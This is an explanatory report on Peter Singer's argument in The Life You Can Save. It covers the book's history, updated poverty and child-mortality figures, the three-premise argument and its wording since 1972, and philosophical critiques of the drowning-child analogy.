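# Peter Singer's argument for giving in The Life You Can Save

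## The book, its author and the question it asks

*The Life You Can Save* is a book about world poverty by the Australian moral philosopher Peter Singer. Random House published it in the United States in March 2009, and a revised edition, free to download, followed in November 2019. Singer argues that people who can afford things they don't need are doing something wrong if they give nothing to charities that prevent suffering and death among the very poor. Most people would agree that giving to such charities is admirable, but Singer's claim that it is wrong not to give is much stronger.

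Singer addresses anyone with money left over after meeting their own needs and those of their dependents. In the preface, he says that a reader who buys bottled water where the tap water is safe has money to spare. Many people who would never call themselves rich meet this test. So do most people in their countries, which means that millions of others could save the same lives, though most don't. The book asks how much a person in that position may keep.

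Singer, who turned 80 in 2026, comes from Melbourne and studied there and at Oxford. He became known for *Animal Liberation* in 1975 and became a professor of bioethics at Princeton in 1999. He has tried to live by his argument for giving, at least in part. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly in 2020 that he and his wife began by giving away 10 per cent of their income in the 1970s, had given a third for the past 10 to 15 years, and were working towards half.

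### From Bengal to a free ebook

Singer first made the argument in response to a refugee crisis. By 1971 a cyclone, a civil war and long-standing poverty had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" that November and published it in 1972. He reported that keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and that all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, after spending more than £275 million on developing the Concorde airliner. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income and whose founders were inspired by the essay, has the full text on its website as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*.

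Singer added that nothing about Bengal was unique except its scale. He wanted a general principle about preventing bad things when doing so takes little sacrifice, and illustrated it with a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can save her by wading in and getting his clothes muddy. Philosophy teachers adopted the essay immediately and still assign it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that more students of moral philosophy had probably read it than any other text.

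The argument reached a wider public in September 1999, when the New York Times Magazine printed *The Singer Solution to World Poverty*. At the height of protests by conservative groups against Singer's appointment at Princeton, the newspaper had invited him to explain his views on the duty to help others. He included telephone numbers for Oxfam and UNICEF. By his own account, repeated in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Call to Aid the World's Poor*, the two lines raised about $600,000 more than usual that month.

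The 2009 book kept the 1972 argument and added material the essay had lacked on why people don't give, what it costs to save a life, whether aid works, and how much to ask of the public. Singer then founded a nonprofit, also called The Life You Can Save, which recommends charities to donors. For the tenth anniversary he acquired the rights to the book and updated it, partly so that he could give away the ebook and the audiobook, which he did. He was still making the case in October 2026, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, using malaria nets as his example instead of Bengal relief.

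### Two aims

In the preface Singer sets himself two goals, which he calls "linked but significantly different". The first is to make readers think about what they owe to people in extreme poverty. He warns that the standard he will present is very demanding and that some might call it impossible. It comes from the three premises and conclusion of his second chapter, which this report calls the basic argument. The second goal is to get readers to give more than they do now. To do that, he thinks he has to step back from the philosophy and ask what changes behaviour. He promises that his closing suggestions will leave most people happier. The level of giving he finally recommends to everyone, the public standard, is much lower than the basic argument requires.

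A reader who moves from giving nothing to giving a small share of her income has done what Singer hoped for under the second goal, but by the basic argument she is still doing something wrong whenever she spends the rest on things she could easily do without. Michael Schur, who created the television comedy *The Good Place*, assures readers in the foreword that they need not bankrupt themselves to abide by the book. That is a fair description of the public standard but a less accurate one of chapter 2, where Singer tells readers to keep cutting back until giving more would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as what the gift would prevent.

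### Extreme poverty, then and now

Singer uses the World Bank's definition of extreme poverty, which is having too little income to meet the most basic needs for food, water, shelter, clothing, sanitation, health care and education. The Bank measures this with the international poverty line. When Singer revised the book, the line was $1.90 per person per day, and 736 million people lived below it.

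The World Bank's poverty line of $1.90 a day already accounts for lower prices in poor countries. It stands for what $1.90 would buy in the United States, and it covers everything a person consumes in a day, including home-grown food. Researchers for the Bank recorded accounts of life at this level from 60,000 women and men in 73 countries. People described eating one meal a day for part of the year, borrowing from a moneylender to pay a doctor and never clearing the debt, and being ignored by the police after a robbery. Singer contrasts this with poverty in rich countries, which is mostly relative. In the United States, 97 per cent of the people whom the Census Bureau classes as poor own a colour television.

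Both the line and the count have since changed. *Poverty's meteoric rise* (2025), by the anti-poverty campaign group ONE, lists the line as $1.00 a day in 1990, later $1.25, then $1.90, $2.15 in 2022 and $3.00 in 2025. According to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), the World Bank sets its line at the median of the national poverty lines in low-income countries. In 2025 that median, across 23 countries, was $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3. Inflation alone would have raised the old line from $2.15 to only $2.38. Most of the remaining increase came from several poor countries raising their own lines, largely because better surveys had found that their people consumed more than earlier surveys recorded.

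The Bank now believes the world's poorest are somewhat better off than it used to think, yet it counts 125 million more people as extremely poor. If the poverty line had risen only with inflation, the 2024 count would have been roughly 540 million instead of the 817 million the Bank reported.

The Bank revised that last number again in September 2026. World Bank (2026) puts it at 824 million, and the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) gives 811 million for 2026, about one person in ten. The 2026 figure is projected from economic growth because the surveys lag. With the $3 line applied to every year, the World Bank's *Poverty* shows a fall from around 2.3 billion people in 1990, so the gap between Singer's 736 million and 811 million does not mean that poverty has grown.

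Singer compares humanity to climbers who have come out of thick cloud and can at last see a route to the summit, and he cites the United Nations target of ending extreme poverty by 2030. He also reported that progress was slowing, and it has since stopped. The share of people in extreme poverty is the same as in 2019, and without stronger growth the World Bank expects the number of people in extreme poverty to be higher in 2030 than it is now. In *Extreme Poverty* (2026), Daniel Gerszon Mahler of the World Bank calculates that the rate will rise from around 10 per cent to around 15 per cent by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths.

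This does little damage to the case for giving, which requires only that some people are in desperate need and that money can help them. But it weakens Singer's answer to readers who think the problem is hopeless, because he reassures them by pointing to the long fall in poverty. The Bank attributes that fall largely to economic growth in East and South Asia, so it was never much evidence for or against the effectiveness of donations.

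His other main figure is that 5.4 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2017, over half of them from conditions that simple, affordable measures could have prevented or treated. The latest estimate, in UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026), is 4.9 million for 2024, or about 13,400 a day. Nearly half were newborns, and the main causes of death at that age are premature birth and complications during labour. Malaria is the largest single cause of death among children from one month to five years old.

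UNICEF warns that different rounds of these estimates are not directly comparable, because each round brings in new surveys and revised birth figures. Singer makes such a comparison when he says that daily child deaths in 2017 were 11,780 below the figure he used for the first edition. His exact number is therefore unreliable, though deaths have clearly fallen. *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), by UN IGME, the United Nations group that produces the estimates, puts the fall in the under-five death rate since 1990 at about 60 per cent. Progress has slowed here too, by more than 60 per cent since 2015.

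### Who counts as affluent

Singer uses "middle-class" very broadly, for people who can go to the movies, take holidays, buy a washing machine, and get through an illness or a spell of unemployment without becoming poor. He reports that in September 2018, for the first time, more than half of all living people were middle-class or above. He says these 3.8 billion people enjoy an affluence that only kings and nobles used to know. Louis XIV, for example, couldn't keep Versailles cool in summer, and his dental care was dreadful by modern standards.

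A reader in London or Chicago may not realise how wide this category is. Rich countries such as Britain set poverty lines at around $30 a day, and Our World in Data finds that 80 per cent of the world's population lives below that level. If half of humanity is middle-class in Singer's sense and only a fifth clears the British poverty line, then roughly three people in ten are middle-class by his measure and poor by Britain's, though the figure is imprecise because the two measures use different methods. Under Singer's argument, those people would have to give less, since they have less to spare. His examples show which readers he mainly has in mind.

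Nearly all of Singer's examples of unnecessary spending come from the United States and Britain. Eight glasses of tap water cost an American less than a penny, and a typical bottle costs about $1.50, yet Americans bought 13.7 billion gallons of bottled water in 2017. A latte costs four dollars or more, while coffee made at home costs pennies. One survey found that people in Britain had on average £200 worth of clothes they never wore. A fashion designer's claim that the average American woman has more than $600 worth of clothing she hasn't worn in a year has weaker support, as Singer more or less admits, but most readers will know from their own wardrobes that people buy clothes they don't wear. Americans spend 6.4 per cent of their income on food, which Singer says someone working a 40-hour week earns in barely two hours. The correct figure is closer to two and a half hours, but the difference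 doesn't affect his point.

Singer also spends a few pages on the super-rich, including the owner of a 180-metre yacht, and then tells readers not to condemn them too readily. Hardly anybody would defend buying bottled water or clothes that are never worn, but in chapter 2 he extends his criticism to spending that people do defend, on concerts, good restaurants and holidays in faraway places.

### Charity or duty

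On the ordinary view, someone who gives money for famine relief deserves praise, but someone who keeps it has done nothing wrong. Philosophers call such acts of giving supererogatory, meaning that they are good to do but, unlike duties, not wrong to leave undone. Singer argued in 1972 that people draw the line between duty and charity in the wrong place, and that giving away money one would otherwise spend on unneeded clothes is a duty. He left open whether any act is truly supererogatory, but suggested that making other people as happy as possible might be.

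Singer is a utilitarian. Sean Carroll, the physicist who hosts the podcast Preposterous Universe, introduced him as probably the most prominent proponent of utilitarianism in modern philosophy. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer writes that consequentialists start from goals and judge actions by how far they further those goals. For a classical utilitarian, the goal is happiness, and an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness for everyone it affects as any alternative would.

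Singer designed his argument for giving so that people don't have to be utilitarians to accept it. He asks readers to agree that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and says in his 1972 essay that they may reach this view "by different routes". His principle also excuses anyone who could prevent the harm only by doing something "wrong in itself". This exception matters to people who believe in rights or absolute prohibitions, but a strict utilitarian hardly needs it. The principle requires people to prevent bad things, whereas utilitarianism requires them to produce the most happiness they can.

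In the book Singer adds support from older religious and philosophical teachings. Jesus told a rich man to sell his possessions and give to the poor. The Hebrew word for charity, *tzedakah*, means justice. The Confucian philosopher Mencius told a king that leaving the granaries shut during a famine and blaming the harvest was like stabbing a man and blaming the weapon. These teachings are good evidence that the idea of a strong duty to the poor is old and widespread, but weaker evidence for the duty Singer has in mind. Jewish tradition requires at least a tenth of income, and Islam requires 2.5 per cent a year of cash and similar assets from those above a minimum level of wealth. Anyone who gives the required amount has met the requirement. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas comes closest to Singer, since he held that whatever people have in "superabundance" is owed to the poor. But Aquinas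 let them provide first for themselves and their families for the foreseeable future, and Singer is not sure they are entitled even to that. Earlier in the same chapter he suggests that someone saving for a comfortable retirement, with money that could save lives now, may be acting as badly as a man who lets a child die to protect his car.

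## The three premises and whether the conclusion follows

Singer opens his second chapter with stories about rescuing strangers, and then warns readers not to lean on them too heavily. Moral intuitions aren't always reliable, he says, and people in different times and places have found very different things acceptable. So he adds an argument that does not rest on intuition alone. In the 2019 edition of *The Life You Can Save* it has three premises, which run almost word for word as follows:

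1. Suffering and death from a lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. If you have the power to prevent something bad, and can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to.
3. By donating to effective charities, you can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything nearly as important.

Singer concludes that if you do not donate to effective charities, you are doing something wrong. An effective charity is one that evidence shows does a lot of good per dollar. He says that anyone who wants to reject the argument has to find a flaw in the reasoning.

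In 1972 Singer declined to defend the first premise and told readers who disagreed with it that they could stop reading. In the book he gives a short defence based on the Golden Rule, which requires people to count the desires of others as if they were their own. He asks readers to imagine being the parents of a boy in Ghana who died of measles because the family could not pay for a hospital. For those parents, the death is about as bad as anything can be. This supports a stronger claim than the word "bad" in the premise. Singer needs the stronger claim because his second premise compares the harm prevented with what the giver sacrifices, and the comparison clearly favours giving because a child's death is so bad.

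The second premise, the sacrifice principle, is the argument's main moral claim. It does not require a person to save other people's children if she could do so only by neglecting her own, because her own children's welfare is at least nearly as important.

Singer deliberately keeps the phrase "nearly as important" vague so that each reader can decide what ranks close to a child's life. He trusts her to decide honestly, and he is confident that everyone buys many things that are far less important. His textbook *Practical Ethics* uses "comparable moral significance" instead. In BBVA OpenMind's *The argument for an obligation to assist*, which restates the textbook's argument, he explains that he left this notion unexamined to show that his argument does not depend on any specific set of values. A utilitarian will probably think that no luxury compares with relieving extreme poverty. Someone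 else may think that private schooling for her children does, but she will admit that stylish clothes don't.

The argument can't settle how much a particular person must give, because "nearly as important" is vague and the answer depends on what she ranks close to a life. The vagueness also makes it harder to tell objections to the second premise from objections to the third, since two people may give the same amount but reject different premises. Someone who thinks that being free to shape her own life matters nearly as much as a stranger's survival can accept the second premise and say that the third becomes false once giving starts to limit that freedom. Someone who thinks her freedom matters much less than a life, but that morality still lets her keep it, has to reject the second premise.

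The third premise claims both that charities prevent suffering and death and that the donor can give without losing anything that matters nearly as much. The second claim is false of many people, including most of those the charities exist to help. It also becomes false of a rich donor once she has given enough, and the argument then no longer applies to her.

Singer's conclusion is oddly weak beside these premises. One small donation would satisfy its literal wording. He plainly means more than that, and the difference between the conclusion he writes and the one he draws from the premises matters to whether the argument is valid.

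### The wording since 1972

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* offers two principles rather than a numbered argument. The strong version requires people to prevent something bad unless they would have to sacrifice "anything of comparable moral importance". By this Singer meant causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. The moderate version applies only to what is "very bad" and excuses anyone who would have to give up "anything morally significant". Singer thought the strong version was correct, but he proposed the moderate one to show that following even a principle he regarded as undeniable would greatly change how people live.

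Teaching notes from Pomona College criticize both the strong and the moderate versions of Singer's principle. Against the strong version, they argue that the pond example supports a much weaker claim. Readers agree that a passer-by must save a drowning child at the cost of muddy clothes, but the example doesn't cover whether he must do so at serious risk to his own life. This criticism is fair, so the strong version needs some support besides the pond. Against the moderate version, the notes point out that breaking a promise is morally significant, so a promise to meet someone for lunch would excuse the passer-by from saving the child.

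This second problem is easier to fix. *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'*, a chapter in an online guide to utilitarianism, takes "significant" to mean weighty, so an interest that merely counts for something, such as a lunch date, is not significant. But the reader still has to decide which interests are weighty, so the moderate version is about as vague as the phrase "nearly as important".

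The book's sacrifice principle is the strong version in plainer English. The word "nearly" makes it slightly less demanding, since a loss can excuse people from giving even if it is a little smaller than the harm they would prevent. Singer dropped the explanation of what counts as a sacrifice, including the explicit exception for acts that are wrong in themselves, so a reader who believes in rights has to add that exception herself.

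Two smaller changes made the book's version more direct. The book replaces "we ought" with "it is wrong not to", so the premise itself rules out the view that giving is supererogatory, which Singer had to argue against separately in 1972. It also replaces "we" with "you". A duty that "we" have could belong to affluent people as a group, with each person owing a share, as the philosophers Liam Murphy and Kwame Anthony Appiah understand it, but "you" is harder to read that way.

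*Practical Ethics*, first published in 1979, came between the essay and the book. In it, Singer put the moral principle first, followed by the premise that extreme poverty is bad. (Earlier editions call it "absolute poverty", as in the chapter *Rich and Poor*.) His third premise was that we can prevent some extreme poverty without a comparable sacrifice, and he concluded that "We ought to prevent some extreme poverty." By saying "some", he avoids the objection that one person's gift is too small to matter. He concedes that no donor will make a noticeable impression on world poverty, but replies that helping a single family out of it is enough to make the premise true. But this version of the argument leaves out money, charities and amounts, although in the same chapter he writes of people giving "time or money" to organisations such as Oxfam.

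The 2009 edition of the book had "aid agencies" where the 2019 edition has "effective charities". The old wording was open to the easy objection that some agencies achieve nothing, so donating to them prevents no suffering. The new wording avoids this objection but makes the conclusion stricter. Someone who gives generously and in good faith to an agency that accomplishes little is now still doing something wrong, whereas under the 2009 wording giving to any aid agency was enough to escape the charge. Singer must now also show which charities qualify.

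He changed his main example as well. In the 2009 text, which Timmerman quotes in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), a donor sends $200 to an agency that can save a child's life for that sum. In 2019 the $200 goes to the Against Malaria Foundation and buys 100 bed nets, which protect about 180 people. Singer did not apply the correction throughout. He still writes that the price of a bottle of champagne or a film, plus a few other savings, would save another child, though in chapter 9 he uses an estimate of $2,041 per death averted for a different malaria programme. One modest gift buys much less than one life, but the third premise still holds, because malaria is a terrible disease even when the patient lives, and most of his readers would hardly miss $200.

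### Luczak's charge that the argument is invalid

Most philosophers who attack the argument deny one of its premises. Timmerman, for instance, calls the argument valid, meaning that its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false, but rejects the second premise. Joshua Luczak (2025) argues in *Rethinking Singer* that the argument is invalid, and that in more than fifty years Singer has never published a valid argument from common-sense morality for the conclusion that people must donate to aid agencies.

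Luczak finds two gaps in the argument. The smaller is that no premise states that anyone is suffering or dying from lack of food, shelter or medical care. He calls this trivial, and it may not be a gap at all, since donating can prevent suffering only if someone is suffering.

The other gap is real, because donating is only one way to prevent suffering and death. A person could also volunteer for an aid agency, travel to help people directly, start a charity, give blood or bone marrow, campaign for better foreign policy, or work on climate change. Even if she must prevent something bad and donating would prevent it, it doesn't follow that she must donate. Similarly, someone who has to get an injured friend to hospital does nothing wrong by driving him there herself instead of calling a taxi.

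Both of the 1972 principles have the same gap. Luczak accepts that the *Practical Ethics* version is valid once Singer adds that some people are in extreme poverty, but its conclusion is too general to show that anyone must donate. He also finds a 2011 version in which Singer starts from the badness of a child's death and concludes that we ought to prevent the deaths of children affected by global poverty, but no premise connects the deaths with poverty.

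Singer's own remarks give Luczak some support. In 1972 Singer said he would sympathise with someone who thought campaigning more important than giving, though he doubted that people would achieve much by preaching what they didn't practise. He also said that anyone who believes population control is the best way to prevent famine should support groups working on that instead. In the book he allows people to put their time, energy and money into transforming the global economy, if they have a feasible plan and can make it more likely to succeed. So he has never thought that giving to poverty charities is the only way for people to do their duty.

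Luczak then tries to build a valid version of the argument from the rest of Singer's work. Its first premises are that people are suffering and dying, that it is wrong not to prevent some of this when we can do so without a nearly equal sacrifice, and that we can do this. Luczak adds that we ought to aid in the most effective way, and that certain aid agencies are the most effective at preventing some of the suffering. The conclusion is that we ought to donate to those agencies and do wrong if we don't.

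Luczak thinks this version is valid, but it still seems to have the old gap. An agency may be the most effective organisation in its field even if donating to it is not the most effective way for a particular person to help. A good malaria researcher, for example, may do more by working on malaria than by donating. To close the gap, Luczak would need to add that donating is the most effective way for each person to help, which is false of some people.

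Luczak's own objection is to the premise about aiding in the most effective way. Singer wants to persuade readers who hold no moral theory, and Luczak doubts that many of them accept this premise. If Singer has to rely on it, he might as well argue directly from utilitarianism. Luczak rejects the premise mainly because it would force people to abandon commitments that make them who they are, an objection that echoes Bernard Williams on integrity.

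Luczak describes someone who believes that historical and structural injustice causes much of extreme poverty, and who cares deeply about living in a just world. Her time and money are limited. If a charity would relieve more suffering than her work for political reform, the premise requires her to give up that work and support the charity. Luczak finds this sad, and too much to ask of a person who is already doing good. He concludes that people must help the poor when doing so requires little or no sacrifice, but that they may choose any meaningful form of help they can justify, even if it doesn't involve money or isn't the most useful thing they could do.

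### Every preventable death, or some help

Singer may not need the extra premise. In the repaired version, Luczak words the sacrifice principle as a duty to prevent "some" suffering and death. Singer's premise instead refers to "something bad", which a reader can take to cover every bad thing a person could prevent without sacrificing anything nearly as important.

Suppose a woman volunteers for an aid agency on Saturdays and spends her spare money in restaurants. Her volunteering prevents some suffering, but not the malaria she could also have prevented by eating at home and donating the money. If the principle covers every preventable harm, she is doing something wrong, however useful her volunteering is. Singer can then reach his conclusion without any claim about the most effective way to help. He only has to add that, however else people help, they leave some suffering that their spare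 money would prevent. That is hard to dispute when hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty. But if the principle requires only that people prevent some suffering, her volunteering is enough and Luczak is right.

The text favours the more demanding reading. Right after the argument, Singer imagines a donor who has just sent off her $200, and he points out that she could save more children at small extra cost, so she must keep cutting back. In 1972 he wrote that we ought to be "preventing as much suffering as we can" without making a comparable sacrifice. Timmerman also takes him to mean that people must donate whenever they can do so without such a sacrifice. The best evidence for the less demanding reading is the word "some" in *Practical Ethics*, but Singer put it there to answer the objection that donations are only drops in the ocean, and he never offers it as a limit on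 the duty.

On the demanding reading, the principle has to apply to one gift at a time, as in Singer's example, where the donor asks after each gift whether she can afford the next. A person with a few thousand dollars could save any one of a great many children but not all of them, and it makes no sense to blame her for each one she fails to save.

His conclusion also needs an exception. Someone may already be spending all her spare money on a promising campaign for reform, or living on very little because she works full-time for the poor. To donate to a charity, she would have to take money from work that may do as much good, or go without things she really needs. The sacrifice principle doesn't imply that she is doing anything wrong, but Singer's conclusion, taken literally, does. The online guide avoids this by concluding only that people ought to donate instead of making trivial purchases,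 and a note leaves open that some third course may be better than either. With that change the argument is valid, and it still applies to almost everyone Singer is writing for, since they spend their spare money on clothes and holidays and seldom on campaigns.

But the demanding reading brings back most of what Luczak objected to. A donor who supports a weak charity could prevent more suffering by switching to an effective one, without giving more. She is therefore doing something wrong unless her loyalty to the weak charity is itself nearly as important as the suffering she could have prevented. Luczak's political reformer is in the same position if her campaign does less good than a donation would. Singer leaves that judgment to her but asks her to be honest, and not many people could honestly say that their attachment to a cause is nearly as important as a child's life. So Luczak's complaint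 about integrity is really an objection to the sacrifice principle. Singer can answer the charge of invalidity only by giving that principle a meaning that many people will want to reject. In 1972 he called it almost as uncontroversial as the claim that starvation is bad, but it seems much more controversial when it applies to every restaurant meal.

Singer would lose more by adopting the milder reading. He would keep a principle that nearly everyone accepts, including Luczak, but an occasional afternoon of volunteering would satisfy it, so he could no longer say that people who spend their surplus on concerts and good wine are doing something wrong.

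### Which premise the critics reject

Luczak names eleven philosophers who reject the second premise and three who reject the third. Hardly anyone disputes the first. The online guide mentions one objection to it, from people who think the world is so overpopulated that saving lives only adds to suffering, and replies that anyone who really believed this would also have to favour closing hospitals.

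Critics of the third premise doubt that donating prevents the suffering Singer has in mind, or that it does so without serious drawbacks. Paul Gomberg, for example, thinks philanthropy distracts people from the institutions that cause poverty, by which he mainly means capitalism.

The second premise has drawn a wider range of opponents. Libertarians such as Jan Narveson hold that we must compensate people we have harmed but have no general duty to help those we haven't. Others, including Richard Miller, Garrett Cullity and Brad Hooker, accept a duty to help but think it requires less than Singer claims. Singer points out that all three still think it wrong to give nothing or only trivial sums. A reader who follows them rejects the second premise but must still accept that most affluent people are doing something wrong.

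Daniel Koltonski describes the most common reply to Singer as an appeal to each person's entitlement to live her own life, which limits what she owes to others. He keeps the demanding duty but concludes from that entitlement that the affluent person is wronged too, because there is so much desperate need in the world that her duty to help crowds out her own projects.

Some critics challenge the support Singer offers for the sacrifice principle. In *Draining the pond* (2020), A. Markoč argues that the principle conflicts with the pond case, because it would have a passer-by leave the child to drown whenever he could thereby save more children in poor countries. Timmerman grants that a person must save a drowning child even if it ruins her new clothes, but denies that this commits her to making the same sacrifice over and over for the rest of her life. This counts against the principle only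 if it covers every preventable death, as it must for Singer's conclusion to follow.

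## The drowning child and the duty to rescue strangers

Singer opens *The Life You Can Save* with a story in which a passer-by on the way to work sees a small child struggling in a shallow pond. No parent or babysitter is in sight, and the child can keep her head above water for only a few seconds at a time. Wading in is easy and safe, but it will ruin a new pair of shoes, muddy a suit and make the passer-by late. Singer's students tell him that of course you should save the child, and when he asks about the shoes and the lost hour or two at work, they dismiss the question.

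Singer then describes a real case from 2011, when a van hit a two-year-old girl called Wang Yue in Foshan, in southern China, and 18 people walked or cycled past as she lay bleeding. A camera recorded most of them looking at her and then looking away. She died in hospital. Singer expects readers to protest that they would have stopped, and he asks whether they aren't already leaving a child to die when they spend money on drinks, films or holidays instead of giving it to an effective charity.

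### Bob and the hiker

The pond is an easy case, because the rescue is sure to work and requires little sacrifice. Singer borrows harder cases from the American philosopher Peter Unger, whose *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) defends a similar conclusion largely through invented examples.

In a hypothetical case Singer discusses, Bob is close to retirement and has put most of his savings into a rare Bugatti that he can't insure. He parks it near the end of a railway siding, goes for a walk, and sees an empty runaway train heading for a child who is too far away to hear him shout. He could throw a switch to send the train down the siding, where it would hurt nobody but would wreck the car. He thinks of his joy in the car and the financial security it gives him, and doesn't throw the switch. People almost always tell Singer that Bob acted badly.

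Bob can't be certain that the child will die, since the child may hear the train and jump clear. Donors can also always find some doubt about whether their money will help, but if doubt doesn't excuse Bob, it shouldn't excuse them. Bob also stands to lose far more than a pair of shoes, which leads Singer to his uncomfortable suggestion about people who save for retirement.

Bob's example may support Singer less than it seems to. Bob's savings are in a sports car, so people may disapprove partly because he loves his car too much. They would probably hesitate longer to condemn him if throwing the switch emptied his pension account. In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry and Øverland (2012) argue that nobody has a general duty to make more than a moderate sacrifice, even to save a child right in front of them, though they accept a much heavier duty in certain cases. A reader who shares their view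 can agree with Singer's students about the shoes and still doubt that anyone must give up a secure old age.

Unger's other case involves no risk of death. A hiker with a badly injured leg asks a driver to take him to hospital. If the driver refuses, the hiker may well lose the leg. If the driver agrees, the hiker will probably bleed on white leather seats that were just restored at great expense. Most people say the driver should take him. The case is relevant to giving because charities prevent a lot of illness and disability as well as deaths. Unger's original gives the driver more reason to refuse than Singer's retelling does. The injured man is a trespasser who carelessly cut himself on barbed wire, and the repair will cost over $5,000, yet readers still condemn the driver.

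### What the stories are for

Singer says these cases reveal a belief that we ought to help people in need, at least when we can see them and nobody else can help. He grants that saving a child in front of you and throwing a railway switch both differ from giving to people far away. His basic argument is meant to extend this obligation to distant people by appealing to reason instead of "pulling at your heartstrings". He presents the pond only as an application of that argument.

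Singer defends the principle mainly by arguing that its vagueness makes it hard to reject, but most readers probably accept it because it seems to explain why they would wade into the pond to save the child.

In *Draining the pond*, Anton Markoč argues that a duty to aid the world's poor whenever this sacrifices nothing of comparable moral importance would sometimes override the duty to save the drowning child at the cost of your shoes. He concludes that you can't consistently hold both, so Singer can't use the judgement about the pond to support the duty to the poor. Markoč allows that Singer could defend that duty from consequentialism, but denies that any sound argument derives it from common-sense morality.

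At ordinary prices, Singer's principle doesn't conflict with the duty to rescue the drowning child. Singer's chapter 9 estimate for one malaria programme is $2,041 per death averted, so donating the price of $200 shoes would avert about a tenth of a death, and under the principle the passer-by should wade in. Her clothes would have to be worth about $4,000 before she could expect to save two other children by selling the clothes and donating the money instead. Even then, she could usually save the child and donate other money.

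A discussion on the blog of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (Haggstrom, 2015) centres on this point, using a similar example from the philosopher Nigel Warburton. One participant objects that the example is convincing only because nobody imagines that the passer-by has other money. Another replies that we can suppose she has already committed every penny to saving 1,562 children, so that only her shoes could save five more. The conflict is then real, but hardly anyone is in that position.

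A principle is still in trouble if it gives a monstrous answer in a merely possible case. Singer's 1972 wording excuses people from doing anything "wrong in itself", so if leaving a child to drown is wrong in itself, nobody has to do it to save five others. But Singer also thinks that failing to donate is much like leaving a child to drown. He could use the exception only by conceding that walking past the pond is a worse kind of act than keeping one's money, which he wants to deny. Markoč therefore seems right that common sense doesn't support the unrestricted principle. A utilitarian can accept leaving one child to drown to save five, but most of Singer's readers aren't utilitarians.

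Mogensen (2019), in *The callousness objection*, argues that people's duty to donate is as strong as their duty to save the child, but that it would still be wrong to let the child drown in order to save more people through donations. If he is right, Singer's principle needs a restriction, but the duty to give is unchanged for typical donors, who never have to choose between rescuing a child and donating.

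### Distance and salience

Nefsky and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Rescuing Ourselves from the Pond Analogy*, think Singer's focus on general principles was a mistake, since people can easily reject his principle and still agree that leaving the child to drown would be horribly wrong. If spending $100 on a restaurant dinner likewise means choosing a small pleasure over a life, then it is wrong too. To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to find a morally important difference between rescuing the child and donating.

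The first difference most people see between the drowning child and a stranger abroad is distance. In 1972 Singer wrote that it made no moral difference whether the person he could help was a neighbour's child ten yards away or "a Bengali whose name I shall never know, ten thousand miles away". He accepted that people can sometimes judge their neighbours' needs better, but thought fast communication and aid workers on the spot had largely removed that reason for helping neighbours first.

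Other writers have invented cases to show that distance alone doesn't matter. Astral Codex Ten's *More Drowning Children* describes a surgeon operating on a patient in China through a remote-controlled robot when a medical student in the patient's room starts to choke. Only the robot can save him, and stopping to help would delay the operation by five minutes. In Richard Chappell's online study guide, *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'*, the pond is in another country and you can rescue the child by pressing a button, which costs you some money. Hardly anyone would say that distance excuses the surgeon or the person at the button from helping.

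Frances Kamm, the leading defender of the view that distance matters, objects that a fair test must compare cases that differ only in distance. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007) she imagines a traveller who comes to a pond where many children are drowning. Only the traveller can help, and she can save one child by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop him out. Kamm then moves the pond to a distant part of the same country and keeps everything else fixed, including the machine, the price and the lack of other rescuers. She finds the duty stronger when the pond is near.

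Her method is better than Singer's, because someone can feel obliged to press the button and still feel more obliged when the child is nearby. But it depends on a comparative judgment that not everyone will share. Her conclusion is also modest, because even if distance weakens a duty, the weakened duty may still require a person to give up new clothes to save a life.

Perhaps people respond to how vivid the need is. Unger compares the driver who abandons the injured man with someone who gets a letter from UNICEF, correctly believes that $100 will keep more than thirty children alive, and throws the letter away. (The cost he assumed was far too low, but the comparison doesn't depend on it.) People condemn the driver severely and the person who ignores the letter hardly at all, though the latter could have prevented more harm for less money. Unger considers each difference between the cases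 and concludes that none justifies the milder reaction. He attributes it partly to the need being less conspicuous and partly to what he calls futility thinking, in which people overlook the children a gift would save because there are so many it wouldn't.

Chappell accepts that salience doesn't affect how strong our reasons to help are, but thinks it affects how much we should blame people who don't. A child drowning in front of someone is hard to ignore, so walking on shows an appalling lack of concern. Distant suffering is easy to ignore, and a person who ignores it may be making an equally serious mistake without being callous.

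This explains why it sounds absurd to treat someone who buys concert tickets like someone who watches a child drown, while leaving the duty to give intact. It also weakens Singer's claim that people saving for retirement are "acting as badly as Bob". By Chappell's account they deserve less blame, because Bob could see the child. A critic could still ask why our milder blame isn't evidence of a weaker duty. Chappell answers that a child doesn't become more important by coming into view, which seems hard to deny.

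### One rescuer, one victim

The passer-by is also the only person who can help, whereas millions of people could pay for a bed net. This difference matters when someone else will help. To test whether it matters otherwise, Nefsky and Tenenbaum imagine six children drowning off a beach where fifty people could each save at least one. If too few people go in, each of the fifty who stays out does wrong, even though no child depends on that person in particular. So someone can have a duty to rescue even when others could do it, and even if it is unfair that they do nothing.

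The passer-by can also see which child she will save, while a donor never learns which child would have caught malaria. People give more readily to a victim they can identify. That is a fact about their motives, but Nefsky and Tenenbaum offer a moral reason why identity could matter. The passer-by's reason is to save this particular child, and helping someone else doesn't fulfil a duty to a particular person. For example, someone who owes help to her friend Larry doesn't meet that duty by helping her friend Mary.

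But they don't think identity is always needed. Suppose a virus is certain to infect exactly one person, nobody can yet know who, and the only cure is for you to throw your expensive shoes into a particular lake. They think you must throw them. They think identity matters when the chance of success is small. They would wade in for a child who is almost certainly dead, but they don't think people must carry a defibrillator on the small chance of saving somebody.

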